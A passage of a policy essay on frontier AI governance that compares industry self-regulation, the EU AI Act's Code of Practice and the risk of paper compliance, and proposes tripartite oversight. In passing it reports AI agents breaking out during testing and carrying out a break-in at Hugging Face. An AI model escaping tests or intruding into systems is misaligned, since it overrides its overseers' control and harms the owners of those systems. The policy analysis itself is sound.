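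The *Alpine* decision concerned expulsion, but a court might treat a ban on a developer's most important model the same way. The SRO would then have to wait for the supervisor's review, and people could keep using the model in the meantime. One solution is to require developers to pass the tests before release, so that any delay keeps the model off the market. The Cato essay suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review. Thomas would also let the supervisor act directly against a developer.

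But giving the supervisor the final say weakens another of Thomas's arguments. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to remove the heads of independent agencies, and Thomas values a self-regulatory organization partly because the president couldn't remove its board. The president could still control the supervisor, which could veto the board's rules and its new members. Thomas would limit the supervisor's power to edit rules and let courts settle disputes. These measures might slow political interference without preventing it.

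### Several regulators instead of one

The Cato essay instead proposes a separate private body for each type of risk. A body for cyber risks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The private bodies would develop and run tests, but the government would make or promptly review any decision to block a release or punish a developer. A common federal minimum would discourage developers from seeking out the most lenient body.

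This plan fits the constitutional limits better, and each agency would supervise a subject it already knows. It suits specialised models, because a model that does only one thing would face only the relevant tests. But a frontier model can pose several risks at once, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies. No agency obviously covers loss of control over a model, either. Under the essay's plan, questions that don't fit one subject would go to the same small Commerce Department unit that Thomas wants to turn into the supervisor.

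### An SRO with a dozen members

The theory of self-regulation suggests that an industry regulator with only a dozen or so members would find them easier to inspect. A frontier developer can't hide among so few members the way the fraudster Bernie Madoff could among thousands of brokers.

A small group can also agree more easily on rules that protect its members. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the large developers a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of following the rules would hardly keep anyone out. This addresses the worry about cost, but members could still write rules that favoured their own type of model over open-source ones.

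An independent majority on the board is the main protection against this, but a small majority may not be enough. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the industry governors all vote together, they need only two of the others to win. The same is true of any board with the margin Thomas recommends. He would also let the industry governors block candidates for the independent seats, so that the industry respects whoever fills them. Thousands of brokerages have varied interests, but a dozen developers that all want to release models sooner may often vote together. Requiring a larger majority to loosen a safety rule would help.

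The threat to bar Google or OpenAI from the market, the harshest penalty, would be hard to believe, like the threat of expulsion from the Forum, because it would disrupt far more people than barring one small brokerage. Suspending a single model is a more credible threat, as the government showed with Fable 5.

An AI SRO would therefore probably be good at developing shared tests and inspecting members, and bad at imposing rules that hurt all of them, such as a pause. Steele (2026) similarly argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that SROs can play a narrow role in governing AI but can't replace public oversight. The supervisor would have to write the rules that cost members the most, which a unit with $10 million a year could not do.

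## The EU Code of Practice as co-regulation

In the European Union, public authorities and private parties already share the work of making AI rules, whereas American lawmakers would have to create an SRO from nothing. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with developers, who can choose whether to sign it.

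### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Article 55 requires the model's provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and sabotage. An open licence doesn't remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

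Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider can show that it complies in three ways:

- **A harmonised standard.** If a provider follows a technical standard from the European standards bodies, the authorities presume that it complies. No such standard exists yet for these duties.
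- **A code of practice.** Until there is a standard, a provider can rely on a code drawn up under Article 56.
- **Alternative adequate means.** Any other provider has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

Following a code gives a developer weaker protection than following a standard, because a code creates no presumption of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, but the Commission could still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

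A signatory mainly gains an easier relationship with its regulator. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce fines for those that do. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures and can expect more questions.

### How the experts wrote the Code

The idea of a code came from governments that were wary of binding rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the developers of these models. The final Act combined binding duties with a voluntary code.

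The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and their work became the safety and security chapter. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The experts were unpaid, and most worked at institutions outside the EU.

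More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), but they did not have equal access. Developers attended special workshops with the chairs. Everyone else could send written comments and ask for a meeting, but otherwise met the chairs only in four large online sessions where few people could speak. Developers' greater access was defensible because they know the technology best and only they can sign the Code, but it also gave them more chances to argue for weaker rules.

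The chairs could adopt rules without consensus, and they adopted some that many participants opposed. But they needed a text that major developers would sign and the Commission would accept. Both happened within about three weeks of publication, which suggests that the chairs had already taken the main objections into account. Outsiders can't easily check whose arguments prevailed, because the chairs signed confidentiality agreements that last until July 2030.

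The experts also had little time. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 30 March to comment, 19 days after it appeared. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

### What changed between drafts

The second draft was nearly twice as long as the first, at 66 pages compared with 36, and added performance indicators for judging whether a company had kept each commitment. The third draft dropped those indicators, which gave companies more freedom in how they met a commitment but made failure harder to prove.

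Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final text requires companies to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but doesn't name discrimination as a risk they must all assess.

The third draft contained sixteen commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment on independent outside assessors, which the final version moved into its rules for testing models.

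### What the safety chapter requires

Each signatory writes a safety framework, reviews it at least once a year and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework covers when the company will test a model during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and who in the company is responsible.

Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose. For each risk, it tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, estimates its likelihood and severity, and keeps monitoring after release. The tests must draw out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could.

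The company then compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four main risks, it must define measurable tiers based largely on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for error. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

Developers choose their own thresholds under the Code, as they do under SB 53, but they have to justify them to the AI Office, which makes a lenient threshold harder to defend. Still, the Code contains no number that would settle a disagreement between a developer and the AI Office.

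The company should also give the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market, with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one. Companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

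Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while there are few good evaluators, but a company could also fail to find one because it offered poor terms.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline could apply to a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face, even if nobody was hurt.

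### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. In August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

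xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore has to prove that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta did sign the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the White House Accord in 2026, but no government can enforce either one. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu.ai were not among the Code's signatories either.

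### Whether the Code is co-regulation

The EU's best-known definition of co-regulation, from a 2003 agreement between its main institutions, describes a law that entrusts the achievement of its objectives to recognised parties in the field, such as businesses or non-governmental organisations. The Code fits this definition only loosely. The Act sets the objectives and leaves the details to others, but the experts who filled them in did not represent the industry.

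A 2018 directive on audiovisual media uses a broader definition, in which stakeholders and public authorities share the regulatory role. The Code clearly meets that one. Developers also write their own frameworks under the Code, so it helps to ask the four questions about each document separately:

| | The Code | A signatory's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | Independent experts, with input from developers and others | The company |
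| Who approves? | The Commission and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate | Nobody outside the company before release |
| Who checks? | The Commission and the AI Board review how well it works | The company, outside evaluators and the AI Office |
| Who punishes? | The Code has no penalties of its own | The Commission, if the company breaks the Act |

The Code is therefore co-regulation, while the frameworks are closer to meta-regulation with a well-informed regulator. They would become enforced self-regulation if the AI Office had to approve them first.

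The 2003 agreement also required co-regulation to be transparent, involve representative parties and serve the general interest. It was not supposed to apply where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake, so a code about how much catastrophic risk society should accept looks like a poor candidate for co-regulation. The institutions replaced the agreement in 2016 and are no longer bound by the exclusion, but the reason for it still makes sense. Elected politicians can answer to voters for such a choice, and nobody who worked on the Code could. The participants never took a formal vote, and no single body controlled the drafting, signing and approval.

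The Commission's own 2013 principles for self- and co-regulation are less demanding. They call for wide participation, clear objectives, open monitoring and a way to settle disputes. The Code does well on participation, despite the developers' workshops. It does worse on open monitoring, because most of the evidence goes only to the AI Office. The signatories have set up a taskforce to apply the Code consistently, but the AI Office chairs it, and it isn't an independent complaints body.

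### What happened to the code on disinformation

The EU's earlier Code of Practice on Disinformation, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed in 2018, was self-regulation. The Commission reviewed it in 2020 and found that companies applied it inconsistently and did not provide enough data for outsiders to check their claims.

A stronger version with 44 commitments followed in 2022. In July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Regulators now use it as a benchmark for whether the largest platforms are reducing the risk of disinformation, and independent auditors check every year whether signatories keep their commitments.

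Some companies pulled back as the code became more serious. Twitter left in 2023, although the Digital Services Act still applied to it. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not carry out the commitments on fact-checking. Signatories could choose which commitments to accept, so a company could stay in the code and avoid its most burdensome parts.

The AI Code is less vulnerable to this because a company has to accept or reject each chapter as a whole. xAI could reject the copyright chapter, but it could not accept the rules on model reports and reject those on outside evaluators. The AI Code also had a law behind it from the start. But it has no yearly audit of whether each company keeps its commitments; the outside evaluators test models instead. Developers could also press for weaker terms at the Code's reviews, which should happen at least every two years.

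### The Commission's first requests

The duties took effect in August 2025, with a longer transition period for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and says that it now expects companies to have prepared.

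Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. But a company that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine, and if a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

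The summer's hacking incidents made the safety questions more urgent. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He also said the Commission was building secure facilities to test models itself. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

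Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. Virkkunen argues that the rules apply throughout a model's life. The Code may give the Commission a stronger basis for acting, because signatories promise to assess and reduce risks during development as well. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so if the Act didn't apply, a broken promise under the Code might have no legal consequence.

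The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models. It had apparently not fined a developer or restricted a model by early December 2026. In its first few months, the office has shown that it is willing to question developers, but not yet how it will respond if their answers are inadequate.

### Whether the Code is voluntary only in name

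Critics can point out that refusing to sign has consequences. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that companies outside the Code may face heightened scrutiny. The Commission could also have imposed common rules if the experts drafting the Code had failed to finish it or had produced an inadequate one. In Black's terms, this looks like coerced self-regulation, because developers had reason to fear something worse.

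Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only one of its three chapters, yet neither had to leave the European market. The AI Act binds both companies with or without the Code, so they must comply, but they have a real choice about how to prove it. They would have much less choice if the Commission rejected every alternative that differed from the Code, so the best test of how voluntary the Code is will be how the Commission treats Meta.

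### Whether developers set their own standard

The other main criticism, that the Code lets developers decide what the law requires of them, is mostly wrong about procedure. Developers didn't write the Code. It requires them to study risks they might prefer to ignore, give outside evaluators access and explain their reasoning to the Commission, which can reject it.

The criticism is stronger on the most important question, which is how much risk is acceptable. Each company proposes its own answer and can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The Office could fix this gradually by comparing the reports it receives. If one company's threshold for cyberattacks were far looser than its rivals', the Office could ask it to explain the difference. But comparison would not help if all the companies chose thresholds that were too loose. The Office would then need its own view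 of how much risk is acceptable.

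## The case that firm-written rules produce paper compliance

A regulator with no view of its own about acceptable risk can still check that a developer has a framework, a testing team and a safety committee. Two critiques suggest that such checks do little good and may do harm. Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argues that when courts and regulators reward companies for having a compliance programme, companies can earn the reward with a cheap imitation, which is cosmetic compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) describes a slower process, legal endogeneity, in which courts come to treat what companies already do as what the law requires.

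The two problems often occur together but need different remedies. In cosmetic compliance, the company pretends to meet an unchanged legal standard, so a better inspector would help. In legal endogeneity, the standard itself changes, which can happen without anyone being dishonest, and an inspector who applied the new standard honestly would find nothing wrong.

### Why a company would buy a paper programme

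Many areas of American law, from securities to health care, reduce a company's liability for misconduct if the company had an "effective" compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a programme can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime, which is fair because no programme catches everything. But courts must then judge, after the event, whether the programme was any good, and Krawiec points out that the outward signs of a good one are easy to copy.

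Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of breaking a law that carries a $40 million penalty. A court will halve the penalty if the company has a compliance programme. A paper programme costs $1 million and changes nobody's behaviour. A real one costs $5 million and halves the chance of a violation. The table shows the company's expected cost, including the programme and the penalty.

| | No programme | Paper programme | Real programme |
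|---|---|---|---|
| Courts reward any programme | $8 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Courts reward only real programmes | $8 million | $9 million | $7 million |
| Courts reward no programme | $8 million | $9 million | $9 million |

If companies are rewarded for having a compliance programme, a company will adopt one that exists only on paper when courts can't tell it from a real one, and a real one when they can. Without a reward it will adopt neither, so the reward is useful as long as somebody can judge whether the programme is real.

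Companies whose managers already take the law seriously also lose out, because they have to buy the standard package of codes and training or risk harsh treatment in court. Krawiec adds that managers who gain from misconduct and bear little of the loss may prefer a weak programme even when it is bad for the company.

The evidence Krawiec reviews is discouraging but thin. More than 90 percent of the largest American companies said they had an ethics code. When one researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they couldn't give specific examples of their company's code changing what they did, and some had never looked at it. Krawiec found only three large studies of the kind of programme that the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it deterred lawbreaking. In one, companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations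 of workplace safety law. The researchers speculated that companies were using the programmes to hide managers' involvement. But a company might also expand its programme because inspectors keep finding violations.

Krawiec accepts that many studies on both sides have flaws. Her evidence shows that the law relies on an unproven assumption, but it doesn't show that compliance programmes never work. The American laws that made factories plan how to prevent pollution apparently did reduce it, and those factories also had to report their emissions.

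### A safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, the kind of document British offshore operators use to show that they have controlled their major risks. BAE Systems had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the official inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and missed the key dangers. The inquiry considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

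The people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the work became "archaeological", meaning that people dug out old design documents when they should have analysed the aircraft afresh. The ministry then accepted the result with little challenge.

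The Nimrod case fits Krawiec's theory only in part. The inquiry found cynicism, but it also found complacency, and people who already believe an aircraft is safe can write a bad safety case without any legal reward for doing so. Frontier developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has released several models without a disaster may start treating each new risk assessment as a formality, even if the new model can do things the old ones couldn't.

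In *Nimrod Review*, a statement by the barrister who led the inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness. Britain therefore kept firm-written safety cases and tried to improve how they were reviewed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that the military had introduced its safety case regime only in 2002, so officials had had little time to learn what a bad safety case looked like. Regulators of frontier AI have had similarly little time to learn this.

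### Whether a failed regime counts as meta-regulation

Fiona Simon's book *Meta-Regulation in Practice* uses a long study of electricity reform in Australia in the early 2000s to make a broader case against relying on companies' internal rules. Coglianese, reviewing the book, agrees that the reform process was often feckless but denies that it is evidence about meta-regulation, which means deliberately trying to get companies to regulate themselves. In his reading, the regulators were "passive, defensive, and weak", made no such effort, and so had abdicated. He also accuses Simon of ignoring peer-reviewed research that finds meta-regulation can work.

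Coglianese is probably right about the definition. If a regulator does nothing, its failure is poor evidence about what an active one could achieve. But if defenders call every failure an abdication, the case for meta-regulation becomes impossible to refute. A fair test would classify a regime by its legal powers, staff and budget before anyone knows how it turns out. Lawmakers also need to know how often regimes that start as meta-regulation end in abdication. If officials tend to become passive once companies are writing the rules, that is a drawback of the approach even though it isn't part of the theory.

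### How companies' habits become law

Edelman developed her theory by studying American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but neither it nor later statutes told employers which policies or offices they had to have. *Working Law*, her 2016 book, describes six stages through which companies' answers to that question became the courts' answers:

1. Lawyers and personnel managers tell employers what the unclear law means, often by stressing the risk of a lawsuit.
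2. Anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices spread from one employer to the next. Many of these structures are symbolic. An office may have no authority to change how managers behave, for example.
3. Managers reinterpret the law's aims in business terms. Racism becomes a personality conflict, and "diversity" comes to include styles of dress.
4. Both sides rely on the structures in disputes. Employees decide that a formal procedure makes a lawsuit hopeless, and employers' lawyers present the same procedure to the court as proof of fairness.
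5. Judges accept the existence of a structure as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate, without asking whether the structure works.
6. The structures become part of what the law means. Employers see that they provide protection in court and have little reason to build anything better.

The Supreme Court encouraged the later stages in 1998 by ruling that an employer could sometimes defend itself against a claim of harassment by a supervisor if it had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. Krawiec reports that some lower courts treated a written policy as enough by itself, though it wasn't supposed to be. In one case, a supermarket employee had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company didn't know about the harassment, because she had not used the channels specified in its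 policy.

### What 1,024 court opinions show

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to examine who won the cases.

The researchers drew the sample from more than 51,000 opinions by taking every fiftieth case. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure, such as grievance procedures and formal evaluations. A judge "deferred" to a structure if the judge used it as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated but didn't seriously examine whether it was adequate. In one case, a company's policy required the employee to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court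 acknowledged this but still found for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges deferred more often over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, they deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

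For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds, after adjusting for the type of case and the people involved. A single deferral would reduce an even chance to one in four. Deferring to a structure helped the employer almost as much as examining it and finding it adequate, and judges deferred nearly twice as often.

These are correlations, and a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policies to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern. It holds when they compare opinions by the same judge, and it is strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also holds in a group of cases where judges were not allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

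A more serious limit is that we can't tell from the opinions which employers had discriminated. Some that won because judges deferred to their structures no doubt deserved to win. The study shows that judges often didn't ask whether the structures worked, but not how often this led them to the wrong decision.

Edelman and colleagues also found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions. The second finding is worrying for AI because nobody can directly observe a model's contribution to catastrophic risk either.

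### Which internal structures work

Some of the structures that employers built were more than symbolic. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared several kinds in 2006. According to a summary by Krieger and colleagues, structures that set tangible goals and held the organisation accountable for them increased the number of women and minority managers. An example is an agreement between an employer and the federal agency that oversees government contractors, with targets and a timetable for hiring or promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minorities did little, and some may have made matters worse for the people they were meant to help.

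This is good evidence against the strongest version of either critique. An employer ran the successful programmes itself, so internal rules as such can't be the problem. The difference seems to be that the employer had promised a countable result by a specific date, so someone could check whether it had delivered.

Frontier developers can copy only part of this, because nobody can count the catastrophes a framework prevented the way they can count women managers. A developer could still commit to steps that outsiders can verify, such as finishing a set of tests before release or fixing a known security weakness within 30 days. By the same reasoning, safety training and an advisory committee with no targets deserve little credit on their own.

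### The same process in privacy law

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) argues that privacy law is going through Edelman's stages. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of their products. Some legal requirements, such as "privacy by design", are so unclear that the people who carry them out largely decide what they mean. Others are clear but concern only procedure, so a company can buy software that produces the required records whether or not it protects anyone's data. He also points to settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission requires a company's encryption to be consistent with "industry standards", which leaves the industry to determine what the government's order requires.

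This research explains how paper compliance can arise in technology companies, but it doesn't measure how much privacy people have lost as a result. It also leaves open what a privacy officer should aim for if industry practice is the wrong standard. Someone has to define that aim, and legislators often wrote vague laws because they didn't know what it should be.

Legislators may copy symbolic structures too. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* finds that most recent American privacy proposals combine individual rights with internal compliance structures, even in states with very different politics. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are at least as similar to one another, since all three require a framework covering the same ten topics.

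*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on financial regulation, identifies three conditions in Edelman's account that make symbolic compliance more likely: ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of success, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules for companies. The first two already exist in frontier AI, and the third is growing as developers hire lawyers and auditors to deal with the new statutes.

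### How a developer's choice could become the legal standard

In frontier AI, legislators have already adopted an industry practice without waiting for a judge to do so first. California made safety frameworks compulsory openly and to correct weak reporting, so it was not deferring blindly to industry. But the companies had settled what a framework looked like before the state required one.

The laws also refer to industry practice when they describe what developers should do. Under SB 53, a framework must explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models with protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art", and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise a state-of-the-art framework. These phrases let the law keep up with technology,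 but they also give developers a chance to define what it requires.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous at hacking only if it takes over a test network in more than half of its attempts, and picks half because it is a round number. Its rivals adopt the figure so that they can compare results, an industry body includes it in guidance, and auditors add it to their checklists. Criminals later shut down a hospital network using a model that had succeeded in 40 percent of its test attempts. The developer replies that it followed industry practice. A court with no other figure to apply may well accept this, and a developer that wanted a stricter threshold would now have to explain why it disagreed with everyone else.

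The same phrases could also raise standards. If "the state of the art" means the best method available, not the most common one, a developer that invents a better test puts pressure on all the others to use it. Which meaning prevails will depend on who interprets the phrase and what information they have. The EU's AI Office, which can compare unredacted frameworks, is better placed than California's officials to insist on the best method. California's courts may have few chances to interpret SB 53, because enforcement depends on the Attorney General bringing a case. Auditors and legislators are therefore more likely than judges to turn common practice into the standard.

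### Whether today's frameworks are only paper

SB 53 makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, so a developer has much the same incentive as the company that buys a paper programme. Anthropic's separate, thinner framework for California fits this pattern. But most lawyers would advise a client to keep optional promises out of a document the state can enforce, so a company can end up with a weaker legal document without anyone intending to deceive the public.

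The public evidence on AI developers' frameworks is much weaker than the evidence on employment. METR's comparison is the most useful evidence on whether the frameworks are specific, and it showed that some lacked capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. But this count has the same limitation as a deferential court opinion, because it records whether a threshold exists and not whether it is any good.

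The best evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks comes from The Midas Project, the watchdog group that compared xAI's and OpenAI's promises with their releases. Its cases show that a developer can interpret its own rules in its own favor when a release is at stake. The cases can't establish how often this happens, because a watchdog looks for breaches and can find only those visible from outside.

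OpenAI's framework seems to have influenced the company's decisions without fully controlling them. OpenAI rated its own coding model as High risk in cybersecurity, a rating it would have had every reason to avoid if the framework were purely cosmetic. But it then interpreted the framework in a way that spared it some of the safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which is the clearest example of a developer weakening its framework. The removal is evidence that the promise had some force, though critics could also take it as proof that such promises are worthless. A company that intended to ignore its policy could have left the text alone and still received credit for it. xAI's conduct looks more like paper compliance, because it kept its limit on dishonest models and argued that the limit didn't apply to the model that exceeded it.

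### Signs of a working framework

The studies of employment, ethics codes and the Nimrod suggest what a regulator or journalist should look for.

| What to check | Working framework | Paper framework |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on decisions | Staff can name a release or a plan that it changed | Staff can describe the framework but give no examples |
| Promises | Results that an outsider can check, with dates | Words such as "appropriate" and "robust" |
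| Thresholds | The company set them before it saw the test results | The company chose or reinterpreted them afterwards |
| Risk assessment | New analysis of each model | Text copied from the last model, which caused no disaster |
| Authors | People who train and test the models | Lawyers or consultants working from old documents |
| Bad news | Records include failed tests and internal disagreement | Every assessment supports the planned release |
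| Revisions | The company says which rules it has loosened and why | Rules disappear, or exceptions grow, without explanation |
| Outside reviewers | They ask hard questions and the company changes something | They accept the document as complete |

According to Risktec, the Nimrod inquiry proposed six principles for better safety cases, including that they should be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people responsible for the equipment. By that standard, the length of an AI developer's framework can be a bad sign, especially if the engineers it is supposed to guide have never read it.

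No single sign is conclusive. A young company may have no example of a delayed release because none of its models has been dangerous enough to delay. Companies would also learn to imitate any sign that regulators rewarded, just as employers learned to produce grievance procedures. A regulator should give most weight to the signs that are hard to fake. A six-week delay to a major release is harder to invent than a convincing account of safety culture, because the company's engineers, customers and rivals would remember it.

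## Whether outside parties can keep developers and regulators honest

Customers and rivals can see that a developer delayed a release, but not the test results behind the decision. A regulator might see those results and still be too close to the company to object. Ayres and Braithwaite, whose enforcement pyramid depends on cooperation between regulator and firm, proposed tripartism as a safeguard. It gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

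In the simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting afterwards and receives the report. The representative can act if the inspector takes no action against a serious hazard. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote in 1992 that most Australian states had recently reformed their laws along these lines.

### How cooperation turns into capture

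The survey of 96 Australian regulators that identified the "benign big guns" also found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms if the agencies oversaw only a few companies in one industry, kept sending the same inspectors and recruited many inspectors from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions encourage capture and corruption, because repeated contact helps each side learn whether it can trust the other to keep a bargain, whether honest or corrupt. Frontier AI also has few companies, and the experts its regulators need have often worked for one of them.

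Governments usually fight capture by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion. But inspectors who will soon move on can't build cooperative relationships, and inspectors bound by rigid rules can't accept a better solution that the rules don't cover.

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a weight, α, that the regulator gives to the firm's interests. A partly captured regulator tries to maximise

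(1 − α) × the regulator's original payoff + α × the firm's payoff

Suppose a firm is cheating. If the regulator gets tough, each side gets a payoff of 1. If the regulator does nothing, the firm gets 5 and the regulator gets 0. A partly captured regulator gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. Doing nothing is then worth 5α to it and getting tough is still worth 1, so it will tolerate the cheating once α exceeds one fifth.

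A little sympathy for the firm can stop a regulator from insisting on a pointless technical rule when the firm has already solved the problem another way. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture and want to keep it. Capture is harmful when it leads the regulator to cooperate with a firm that isn't cooperating in return.

Tripartism makes harmful capture more expensive, because the firm has to win over everyone who can enforce the law. Suppose cheating is worth $10 million to a firm, and capturing the regulator or any one group costs $4 million. If only the regulator can enforce the law, the firm gains $6 million by capturing it and cheating. If two groups can also sue, capturing all three costs $12 million, so the firm is better off complying.

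### Who guards the guardian

A firm can capture a public-interest group too, and it could also capture a second group appointed to watch the first. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making each group's position contestable. They borrow the idea from economics, where a company with few competitors may still keep its prices low if a new competitor could easily enter the market. Similarly, a group's leaders have reason to stay honest if their members can vote them out or another group can take their seat. A firm that captured every existing group would give its critics a reason to start a new one.

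Outside parties can keep developers and regulators honest only if ordinary members of many groups can find out what their representatives agreed to, which is difficult in frontier AI. A developer can't safely show thousands of people how its model helped with a biological weapon. The government could show the details to a few representatives with security clearance, but other members would then struggle to judge whether those representatives had given in. Publishing each decision and its reasons, without the dangerous details, would solve part of the problem.

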